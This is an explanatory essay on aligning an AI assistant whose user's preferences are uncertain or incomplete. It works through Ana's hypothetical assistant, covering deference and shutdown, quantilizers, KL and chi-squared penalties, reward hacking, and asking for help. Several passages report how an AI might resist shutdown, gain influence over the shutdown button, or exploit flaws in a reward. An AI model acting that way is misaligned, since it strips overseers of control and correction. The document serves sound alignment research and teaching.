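Suppose Ana's assistant is deciding whether to write the letters and would otherwise arrange the shorter week. Writing them without asking is worth 7 units on average. If Ana knows her own preferences, asking first is worth 9 on average, because she would approve under u1 and u2 and refuse under u3, giving values of 12, 9 and 6. For the implant, acting without asking is worth −19 and asking first is worth 17.3. As long as asking has no drawbacks of its own, asking someone who knows her own preferences never has a lower expected value than acting without asking, because she picks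 the better option whichever utility function is correct.

Benavoli and colleagues extend this analysis to a machine that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options, some of which may be mistaken. They find that a machine with a single best estimate of her utility function gains nothing by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. A machine that represents its uncertainty may gain, depending on how uncertain it is and how often she is wrong. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, the machine with a single best estimate never deferred.

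Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that the incentive to defer may not last. In its example, an AI with three candidate utility functions sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. The AI might infer that it has been pursuing the wrong function and let them take over. But a capable AI could instead avoid shutdown, learn as much as possible about which function is correct, and then pursue that one. This may well have a higher expected value than letting people continue without it. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

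The danger comes from a learning procedure that leads to the wrong utility function. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about which colour they prefer. Once it has asked them, it has no further reason to let them stop it.

Designers could try to make some of the uncertainty impossible to resolve. Arbital answers that an AI which expects to learn nothing more will simply maximise the average

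p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + p₃U₃,

where the p's are its final probabilities. If it believes that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the correct function, it also has no reason to defer to them.

Ana's assistant could end up here if it treats a gap as uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. If it gives the functions equal probability, the letters average 7 units and the shorter week averages 6. The assistant would write the letters and see no point in asking Ana, since it thinks it couldn't learn from her answer which function is correct.

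Russell disagrees that deference would disappear. In his reply to Astral Codex Ten, he maintains that an AI that starts with a weak prior and converges gradually would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original analysis. He also rejects the complaint that learning values only moves the problem up a level. He argues by analogy that someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down an algorithm and proving it correct.

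Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted part of this reply, agreeing that a rule for learning all human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves. But if the rule is wrong, he argued, the AI will pursue whatever it learned and won't let anyone correct it. Arbital's page acknowledges that a prior which reliably led to people's true values would make this much less of a problem. Anyone who doubts that designers can find such a prior will want a reason for the AI to accept correction that doesn't depend on the AI's uncertainty.

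The philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) raises a similar concern in *Aligning AI with Human Values*. She expects that a machine will at some point treat its learning as complete, and sees no guarantee that what it has learned will match what people want. It is also hard to tell a machine all the limits that people leave unstated. If someone says she wants to go to the store, the machine might conclude that she wants to go every day.

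### When the set describes the person

Economists also use sets of utility functions to represent a person who doesn't rank every pair of options. In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped the assumption of complete preferences from expected utility theory and kept most of the rest. He showed that a single function can still give x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x to y, but a higher number doesn't imply that she prefers x.

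In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how a set of functions can represent the preferences completely. Under standard conditions, there is a set U such that

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Here x and y may be lotteries, in which case u gives their expected utility. We can call this the unanimity rule. When the functions rank x and y differently, the person has no preference between them, so an assistant has no hidden ranking to find.

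If Ana's three functions describe her incomplete preferences, the rule gives her assistant very little guidance. All three rank the shorter week above her present routine, so the assistant can rule out A. They disagree about every other pair, so B, C and D remain permissible, including the implant, even though it is worth −100 under u2.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a stricter rule that keeps only the options that are best under at least one function. It keeps the same three options here, but it can exclude a good compromise. Suppose the assistant could also draft letters for Ana to finish herself, worth 11 units under u1, 8 under u2 and 5 under u3. No other option is better under all three functions, so the unanimity rule keeps it. But it isn't the best under any of them, so the stricter rule discards it, even though its mean of 8 is the highest.

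Philosophers distinguish this kind of incomparability from indifference with a small-improvement test. Suppose Ana has no preference between the letters and the shorter week, and we add another half hour of free time to the shorter week. If she had thought the two equally good, she should now prefer the shorter week, so if she still has no preference, she wasn't indifferent. On her scale, half an hour is worth about 0.3 units, which leaves the shorter week worse than the letters under u1 and better under u3. It would have to improve by more than 6 units to be better than the letters under every function, and by more than 34 to be better than the implant.

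The test can give a false result if Ana doesn't notice or care about half an hour. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish conflicting utilities from a limit of discernibility, where two options have utilities too close for a person to tell them apart. An improvement that Ana clearly values but that still doesn't settle her choice would be better evidence of a gap.

### What forced choices conceal

Benavoli and colleagues model how an annotator with two utility functions makes a forced choice between options she cannot compare. For each choice, she draws a random weight, uses it to combine the two functions, and picks the option with the higher total.

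Suppose Ana does this with u1 and u3 when she chooses between the letters and the shorter week. The letters are 6 units better under u1 and 6 units worse under u3, so she picks them whenever u1 gets more than half the weight. If that weight varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she will choose the letters about 84 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices would score the letters about 1.7 units higher than the shorter week, although she never ranked them above it.

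If a system assumes that Ana has a single utility function, she will appear to have a mild preference and to make mistakes 16 percent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who chooses this way looks like a person with one utility function and noisy choices, and that the noise is greatest when her real functions strongly disagree. In their assistance game, a machine that doesn't represent its uncertainty will then never defer to her, even if she is perfectly consistent whenever her functions agree.

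They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and learning several utility functions from their answers. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning no other action is better for her under every function. But this guarantee doesn't rule out acting without asking her. In their model, the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better under all her functions. If the assistant asks Ana about the letters, she therefore stays with the shorter week, which is worth 6 under each function. Writing the letters without asking is worth 12, 9 and 0, so neither action dominates the other.

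### Trading in circles

If an assistant may make any swap that Ana's utility functions don't unanimously reject, it can also leave her worse off. Suppose it has arranged the shorter week, and someone offers the letters instead. Her preferences don't rank the two, so it may accept. Someone then offers to swap the letters for her original routine, and it may accept again because those are also unranked. Ana is now back in her original routine, which all three functions rank below the shorter week. If the assistant then paid a small fee to restore the shorter week, someone could repeat the cycle and charge her each time, which is the money-pump argument against incomplete preferences.

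The unanimity rule allows these swaps but doesn't require them, so it doesn't assure Ana that her assistant won't make them. Comparing whole plans gives her more assurance. Keeping the shorter week is better than making two swaps that end in her present routine, so an assistant that can foresee both offers won't make both swaps. An assistant that can't foresee them can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse than that. After exchanging the shorter week for the letters, it would refuse to exchange the letters for her present routine.

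These policies avoid the loss, but they make the assistant's choices depend on its history. If it had never held the shorter week, it could move from the letters to her present routine. Critics suspect that such an agent will gradually act as if its preferences were complete. Sami Petersen defends incomplete preferences against this kind of criticism in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes that paper as a complement to Elliott Thornley's approach to making AI systems that people can switch off. Some dependence on history seems acceptable for an assistant, because it can stick to a plan without claiming that Ana has made up her mind.

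Thornley's approach gives the AI incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person has the incomplete preferences, and the machine has to represent them.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues argue that an AI also needs non-Archimedean preferences for shutdown. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains always add up to more than any large one. This is a problem for an AI that should shut down when told to, neither prevent nor cause the command, and otherwise do useful work.

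Suppose the machine gets a bonus for obeying the command, added to the value of its tasks. With a bonus of 100 units, Ana's assistant will normally obey. But if u1 is correct, and disobeying would let the assistant provide the implant, each week with the implant is worth 34 units more than the shorter week. Over three weeks the difference is 102 units, which is more than the bonus, so the assistant disobeys. If there is no limit to how many tasks the machine may have, a larger bonus only delays the problem. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the assistant would have no reason to prefer useful work to useless work.

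Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic rule. The machine first compares plans by whether they obey the shutdown command and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can outweigh disobedience. By their own mathematics, a finite bonus for obedience is enough whenever the total value at stake has a known limit, although they describe the lexicographic rule as a requirement for safe AI.

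An assistant that had learned all it could about Ana would still have a reason to shut down, because this kind of obedience doesn't depend on uncertainty. The command must still be clear. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They also warn that a machine that plans over time might accept a worse outcome now to gain influence over the shutdown button later. They leave the implementation to future work.

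The rule wouldn't help with the letters if Ana hasn't told the assistant anything about them. It gives her a reliable way to stop the assistant after she notices a problem, but until then the assistant still has to choose among B, C and D.

### Averaging for ignorance and for gaps

When the problem is ignorance, averaging is well justified, because one of the three functions is correct and the weights estimate how likely each is to be that one. The assistant can improve those estimates by learning how similar people feel about letters written by software. If it splits the probability not assigned to u3 evenly between u1 and u2, it should write the letters when u3's probability is below 3/7 and otherwise arrange the shorter week. Asking Ana still has a higher expected value than acting on the average, if asking is little trouble.

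When there is a gap, meaning Ana has no settled preference, it is unclear what the weights measure. Suppose we split u3 into two functions that value Ana's four options identically but disagree about whether she should also phone her friends herself. If we give all four functions equal weight, the letters are worth 5.25 units on average and the shorter week wins. If Ana had a preference and the assistant just didn't know it, this would be a mistake, because describing a possibility in more detail doesn't make it more probable. But if she has no settled preference, there is no probability to preserve, and the weights are exchange rates between her free time and her friendships that the assistant has chosen for her.

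Someone could defend averaging by treating the weights as predictions of which function Ana will eventually settle on. The probabilities would then refer to a fact, though a future one. This defense works reasonably well if the assistant's actions don't affect which function she settles on, but it works badly for the implant, because life without sleep could change what she values.

The worst-case rule avoids weights and protects Ana from the implant, but a single pessimistic function can exclude an option she might have embraced. Under unanimity, no function can exclude an option alone, and the assistant is left with three options. It could stay with the shorter week until a unanimous improvement appears, but this favours what she had already happened to consider.

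Chang would return such a choice to the person. She argued in earlier work that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Her Parity Framework for AI design brings people in when they face hard choices. Their responses may change their values as well as reveal them, and the machine should follow that change. If Ana decides to let the assistant write her letters, she may be deciding what kind of friend to be rather than reporting a preference she already had. Chang's approach fits a gap better than any rule for combining u1, u2 and u3.

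Chang doesn't think preferences are the right standard for alignment. A narcissist might keep his preferences even after correcting every factual and logical error, and they still wouldn't reflect human values. She also argues that developers use measurable proxies for values in too many situations. Amazon, for example, built a recruitment system that looked for people like its past successful employees. Most of those employees were men, and the system marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. Free time is a similar proxy in u1, which fits Ana's ordinary weeks but leaves out her body and her friends.

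The Parity Framework would therefore take values themselves as inputs and use separate algorithms for groups of choices in which the same things matter. It isn't clear how a machine could process a value such as friendship without some measurable stand-in for it. An assistant can return hard choices to people without solving that problem, but it has to recognise which choices are hard. If it keeps only u1, it won't recognise the implant as a hard choice and will book the operation. An assistant that keeps every possible extension will treat every unfamiliar choice as hard and return them all to Ana.

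## Staying close to familiar behaviour and asking for help

Ana's assistant could avoid most of the danger from the implant by rarely choosing anything so unusual. Some proposals do this by limiting how far the assistant may move from behaviour that people already accept, without correcting errors in the learned score. Others have the assistant notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask someone for help. Neither approach requires a complete utility function for Ana, so both might work even where her preferences have gaps.

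### Choosing at random from the best familiar actions

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

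Suppose human assistants in Ana's situation would keep the present routine (A) 60 percent of the time, arrange the shorter week (B) 37 percent, write the letters (D) 2 percent and book the implant (C) 1 percent. Her assistant has learned u1, and q is 0.1. It fills the top tenth from the highest score down, then divides each share by 0.1:

| Option | Score under u1 | Base probability | Share of the top tenth | Quantilizer's probability |
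|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: implant | 40 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| D: assistant writes to friends | 12 | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| B: shorter week | 6 | 37% | 7% | 70% |
| A: present routine | 5 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

An action's share of the top fraction cannot exceed its base probability p(a), so the quantilizer's probability P(a) is at most p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

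Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, which makes the method attractive when the learned score omits something.

Suppose u2 is correct. For Ana, let the cost be the amount by which u1 overrates an option, which is 140 units for the implant and 3 for the letters. The average cost is 1.46 under the base distribution and 14.6 under the quantilizer, which is exactly the bound. Ana's average utility is −4, compared with −100 if the assistant maximised u1. But imitating the human assistants would give her 4.4, and no value of q below 1 does better.

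MIRI reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee. Any strategy that guarantees a factor of 1/q for every possible cost must keep each action's probability to at most p(a)/q, because the whole cost might fall on that action. Within that limit, an agent gets the highest learned score by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it can, starting with the best. Best-of-n sampling, which developers of language models already use, has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its base probability.

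The quantilizer's behaviour depends heavily on the base distribution. If human assistants booked the implant once in a million weeks, the quantilizer would book it once in 100,000 weeks. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

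MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose Ana's friends stop writing back only after ten consecutive weeks of software letters. An assistant that quantilizes each week separately is ten times as likely as the base distribution to write them in any one week, and ten billion times as likely to write them ten weeks in a row. Quantilizing over whole ten-week plans could bring the factor back down to ten. Permanent actions are a more immediate worry, since a 10 percent chance of the implant every week becomes a 99.6 percent chance of it within a year. Quantilizers can also do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad effects. These effects may balance out in human behaviour, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the benefit.

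### Penalising distance from a base policy

Developers more often keep a language model near its original behaviour with a KL penalty. If π₀ is the base policy and R the learned reward, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where a larger β means a stricter penalty. To find the best policy, we differentiate with respect to π(a), adding a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

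R(a) − β(log[π(a)/π₀(a)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging shows that π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as the base policy with an exponential tilt towards reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as a posterior distribution, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

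With Ana's base distribution and u1 as the reward, the agent books the implant 5 percent of the time when β is 20, 24 percent when β is 10, and 91 percent when β is 5. Unlike the quantilizer, which uses only the ranking of the scores, this agent also responds to their size. If a larger error had given the implant a score of 400 instead of 40, the quantilizer would still book it 10 percent of the time, but the agent with β = 20 would almost always book it.

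The two methods also behave differently even when their KL divergence from the base policy is the same. Ana's quantilizer has a divergence of 1.14 nats. If we choose β so that the KL-penalised agent has the same divergence, that agent books the implant 39 percent of the time. KL divergence is an average, so most of it can come from a large increase in the probability of one attractive option.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the base policy produces a response with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could raise this probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The divergence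 is about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the high rewards are all errors, the responses are no better on average than before.

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They tested two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03.

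This search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and independence probably fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence between error and true value explains the overoptimisation found in the 2022 gold-model experiment. If errors average zero at every level of true value but are larger for mediocre responses than for good ones, selecting very high scores still mostly selects mediocre responses whose errors happened to raise their scores.

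Designers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but this can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

### When the base policy is a prediction

Ana's example assumes that human assistants actually book the implant 1 percent of the time. But in most language models, the base policy is a network trained to predict what people would write. It may assign the booking a 1 percent probability only because its training data didn't include the situation and so gave no basis for ruling the booking out.

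*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a predictor does not keep an agent close to the people it imitates. Suppose human assistants never book the implant, and the predictor matches them except that it gives booking the implant a 1 percent probability. The KL divergence of the human policy from the predictor is 0.01 nats. An agent that always books the implant has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the predictor, but an infinite divergence from the human policy.

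More training data would help less than we might expect. An ideal Bayesian predictor would assign weight to every computable hypothesis about how the human assistants behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E and afterwards maximises the learned reward. Data from before E cannot separate the two, so if the second program is only Δ bits longer, its weight stays at least 2^−Δ times that of the first until E. An agent can wait for E and then follow the second program, with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about Δ bits.

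Δ depends on how long it takes to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy, but not directly on the amount of data. As the data grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For Ana's assistant, the first week in which anyone sells a sleep-removing implant would be a simple enough event.

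Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor in the proof, cannot run on a real computer, so the researchers also trained a language model. It played a teacher in a conversation and received a higher reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The same base model, Mixtral, played the student and served as the base policy. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher used most of the budget at the start, since staying silent used little once both sides were silent. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence, with moderate success.

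Making an action certain when people take it in one conversation out of 22,000 requires a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent probably diverged more from people than from the model of them. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons. The experiment doesn't test the whole theory, since the simplicity of silence didn't come from its being optimal, but it shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that its base model had failed to rule out. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget didn't make silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting total divergence rather than the average per word.

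They propose a more cautious predictor, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis about the human assistants gives actions A, B, C and D probabilities of 60, 39, 0 and 1 percent, and another gives 60, 35, 3 and 2 percent. The lowest values are 60, 35, 0 and 1 percent, which add up to 96 percent, so the agent asks for help with the remaining probability of 4 percent.

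If the set contains the true hypothesis, the cautious predictor never gives an action more probability than people do. Any KL limit relative to the predictor is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to people, so the agent cannot book an implant that no human assistant would book. Requests for help become rare enough that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

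### Correlation on familiar behaviour

Keeping an agent near a base policy makes most sense if the learned reward works well there. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define reward hacking. A reward function is a proxy for the true reward if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns.

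In their traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But an optimiser can raise average speed in ways that lengthen commutes. Under the definition, a proxy can be badly wrong in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

Suppose u2 is correct and Ana's base probabilities are 61 percent for A, 37 percent for B, 2 percent for D and one in a million for C, the implant. The correlation between u1 and u2 is then 0.94. By this definition, u1 is an excellent proxy, and an assistant that maximises it and books the implant is reward hacking. With the earlier probability of 1 percent for the implant, the correlation is −0.94 and u1 is not a proxy. A thousand ordinary weeks would almost certainly include no implant, so an assistant that looked only at those weeks would find a high correlation in either world.

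Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which for a single choice is

χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent favours rare actions. Always choosing an implant with a base probability of one in a million gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats but a χ² divergence of 999,999. In the example of heavy-tailed errors, where KL divergence fell towards zero as t grew, χ² divergence would rise roughly as 100t.

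They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If r is the correlation and we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, a simple version of the bound is

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √χ².

The last term covers the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't explain. In Ana's case with the one-in-a-million implant, always arranging the shorter week gives a lower bound of about 0.02 standard deviations, so it is sure to improve on the base policy. For the implant, the bound is about −296, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

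The second change is that Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares how often two policies visit each situation and act in each way there, whereas current practice compares the actions they would take in each situation. A driver who always steers slightly to the left may choose nearly normal actions and still leave the road. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and language-model training, the new penalty gave a higher true reward than the usual one in all four. The chi-squared version was less sensitive than KL to the choice of penalty strength.

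### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Penalties make an agent less likely to take an unfamiliar action, but the agent doesn't learn whether the user would welcome it. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. People could supervise the robot constantly, but they may react too slowly to prevent a mistake, and there may be too few of them. Plaut proposes that the robot recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, stop and ask for help.

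Detecting unusual inputs is already difficult in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. In 2026, Pavel Czempin, Plaut and others let an agent hand the rest of a level over to an expert. They compared methods for deciding when to hand over, measuring how often the agent asked for help and how many points it earned. Several established detection methods did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that they were built to find more obvious changes than a small yellow coin in a new place.

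Two simple rules for when to ask for help worked best. Under one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. Under the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so it was more likely to have got help the longer a level went on. The second rule works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. It would be little use to Ana, whose assistant could book the operation in its first week, before it had asked for help.

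Language models seem to carry some information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The chat models' probabilities were poor estimates of their chance of being right, but answers given a high probability were more likely to be right. Every question had a correct answer, so the study tested whether models can detect that they don't know an answer that exists.

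A 2025 study by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and others tested twelve language models on 144 tasks closer to what Ana's assistant does. The models used simulated tools, with or without instructions to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just telling the agent it could quit raised safety by 0.17. The study did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

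### Guarantees for an agent that asks

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Most algorithms that learn while acting try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is safe only if no single mistake does too much harm. Plaut gives the example of two buttons, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that can learn which is which only by pressing one won't find out until its choice is permanent.

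A mentor can show the agent which button to press. In a 2025 theorem by Plaut, Juan Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, the agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks when its situation is too unlike anything it has seen. Let regret be the gap between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's over T steps. They prove that an algorithm exists for which

regret/T → 0 and questions/T → 0 as T grows,

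even in an environment with permanent consequences and no resets. If the number of questions grew as the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask about 10 times in the first 100 steps and 100 times in the first 10,000.

If Ana is the mentor and u2 is correct, an early implant would leave her 106 units worse off than the shorter week would, in every later week. The total loss grows in proportion to T, so meeting the first limit requires the chance of such a mistake to shrink towards zero as the period gets longer.

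The theorem assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to others, but less reliably the less similar they are. It also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn. The algorithm must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. If the assistant's description of a week omits who wrote Ana's letters, option D will look just like her present routine and the assistant won't ask for help.

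Liaw and Plaut (2026) removed the mentor. Their agent can follow the policy it learned in training or abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. It knows how far each situation is from its training, and it assumes that rewards change gradually with distance. It explores nearby situations first, abstains in remote ones, and explores a wider region when it has longer to act. Its average regret also tends to zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Ana's implant fits this model badly because there is no small version of it to explore, so the agent would probably abstain.

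### Rare actions, valuable actions and undecided mentors

An action's probability is poor evidence of its value. Most people would never book Ana's lunch for 12:07, but doing so is harmless. Writing her letters could be much more common, even though it is her worst option under u3. If 30 percent of human assistants wrote them, the quantilizer's top tenth would consist of the implant and the letters, and the quantilizer would write the letters 90 percent of the time.

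Chi-squared penalties have the same limitation, although Laidlaw and colleagues add a check on whether the proxy tracks the true reward. That check needs Ana's true utilities, so, like the gold-model experiments, it can't be used to judge the implant if her utilities don't cover it. A quantilizer still limits how often the assistant takes the action, whatever she later thinks of it.

Caution also excludes useful new actions. If u1 is correct, the quantilizer earns Ana 10.6 units on average, while the implant would earn her 40. If a person would think of an excellent plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to choose it reliably, and the bound then allows expected harm to grow by a factor of a million. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), limiting optimisation would probably not be worthwhile, because it restricts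 everything the agent plans and does. Cohen and colleagues concede that their method may limit what superhuman systems can achieve, but they still expect it to allow decently superhuman performance.

Asking Ana can avoid this problem, because she can approve something no human assistant has done before. This works if she has a view on the implant and can handle the question, but Dai doubted that people could handle many of the questions a powerful AI might ask.

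If Ana has no settled view, the theorems still apply formally, but they measure success against the mentor's own choices. Her answer might depend on whom she had just talked to or whether she was having a bad day. The agent would still treat a hesitant answer as a correct demonstration and apply it to similar situations, such as a drug that halves the need for sleep, so it could base a general rule about her body on that one answer.

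If Cohen and colleagues' cautious predictor considers two hypotheses, one in which Ana always accepts the implant and one in which she always refuses, it will instead do nothing but ask, because the lowest probability of each choice across the hypotheses is zero. In Plaut's model, Ana can't reply that she hasn't decided, because the mentor answers by demonstrating an action. If she keeps her shorter week while she thinks, the assistant will record a refusal. Designers could let her answer "undecided" and have the assistant ask again later, but then its questions might never become rare, because she might never make up her mind.

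## Written specifications and the role of an assistant

Suppose Ana had a human assistant who didn't know whether she would want the implant. He wouldn't need to estimate what it would be worth to her, because he would know that booking it was not his decision. Some researchers propose that, in cases that a user's preferences don't cover, an agent should follow norms like this one, which belong to the assistant's role, instead of extending her utility function. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and GPT language models, have each published a long document that contains such norms.

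### Why matching preferences suits only limited tasks

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors criticise four assumptions that they call "preferentist". The first is that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and the second is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The third and fourth define alignment. An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as it can, and with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

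The definition for one person works only if her preferences are complete, stay the same over time, and don't depend on context or other people. Ana's preferences fail at least two of these conditions. She may have no view of the implant, and her answer may depend on whether she has just talked to a friend or a surgeon. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors also think that people construct preferences from reasons and values. If so, an AI that matches someone's preferences may miss the reasons and values behind them.

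They accept that a learned reward function can work for a narrow task where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. If Ana's assistant only booked train tickets, she could easily say how many minutes a cheaper fare was worth to her, and a function fitted to her answers might work for years. An assistant that can also arrange surgery needs a rate for trading free time against an unaltered body, which she has never set and might refuse to set. Armstrong would object that even a narrow task has side effects involving other values, but a ticket-booking assistant with access to nothing else has few ways to cause them.

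The paper therefore proposes that a system of limited scope should meet the norms of its task, context or role, and that a general-purpose one should meet "the normative ideal of a good assistant". We expect good assistants to keep confidences, to mention mistakes they notice, and not to sign things in their employer's name without permission. These norms would apply equally to Ana's assistant whichever of u1, u2 or u3 described her best.

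Zhi-Xuan and co-authors object that current training methods do not distinguish people's judgements about particular norms from their preferences all things considered. This distinction is useful where preferences have gaps. Ana may have no answer when asked whether she would like to live without sleep, but she will probably say no at once when asked whether her assistant may book permanent surgery without telling her. The second question lies inside her domain of validity, although it concerns the same implant.

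The paper covers many topics, and its arguments are brief. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors present it as a critical review and a research agenda, and they leave the content of the norms for everyone affected to negotiate.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026, replacing one from May 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). In *Claude's Constitution* (as of June 2026), Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It prefers rules where errors would be very serious, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

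OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents on September 12, 2025, comparing a model to a consultant whose client has agreed to a scope of work. The October 27 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) sets out these principles in detail, and the company's notes on the next two revisions mention no change to them.

A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also clarified how a model should use judgement in unfamiliar situations and revised the guidance on side effects, so some of the 2025 wording may no longer apply. The emphasis on values and judgement seems to bring the Spec closer to Anthropic's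 approach.

Both companies want models to infer wishes that the user hasn't stated. Anthropic tells Claude to consider what a user is asking for, why she wants it and which standards she takes for granted, such as not switching to another programming language. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what she "really" wants. The 2025 version of OpenAI's specification tells the model to assume, unless told otherwise, that a user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". That is a sensible assumption when the model knows little about the user. Ana's assistant can use it to infer that she wouldn't want to waste money, but can infer little about the implant if the average person has never considered living without sleep.

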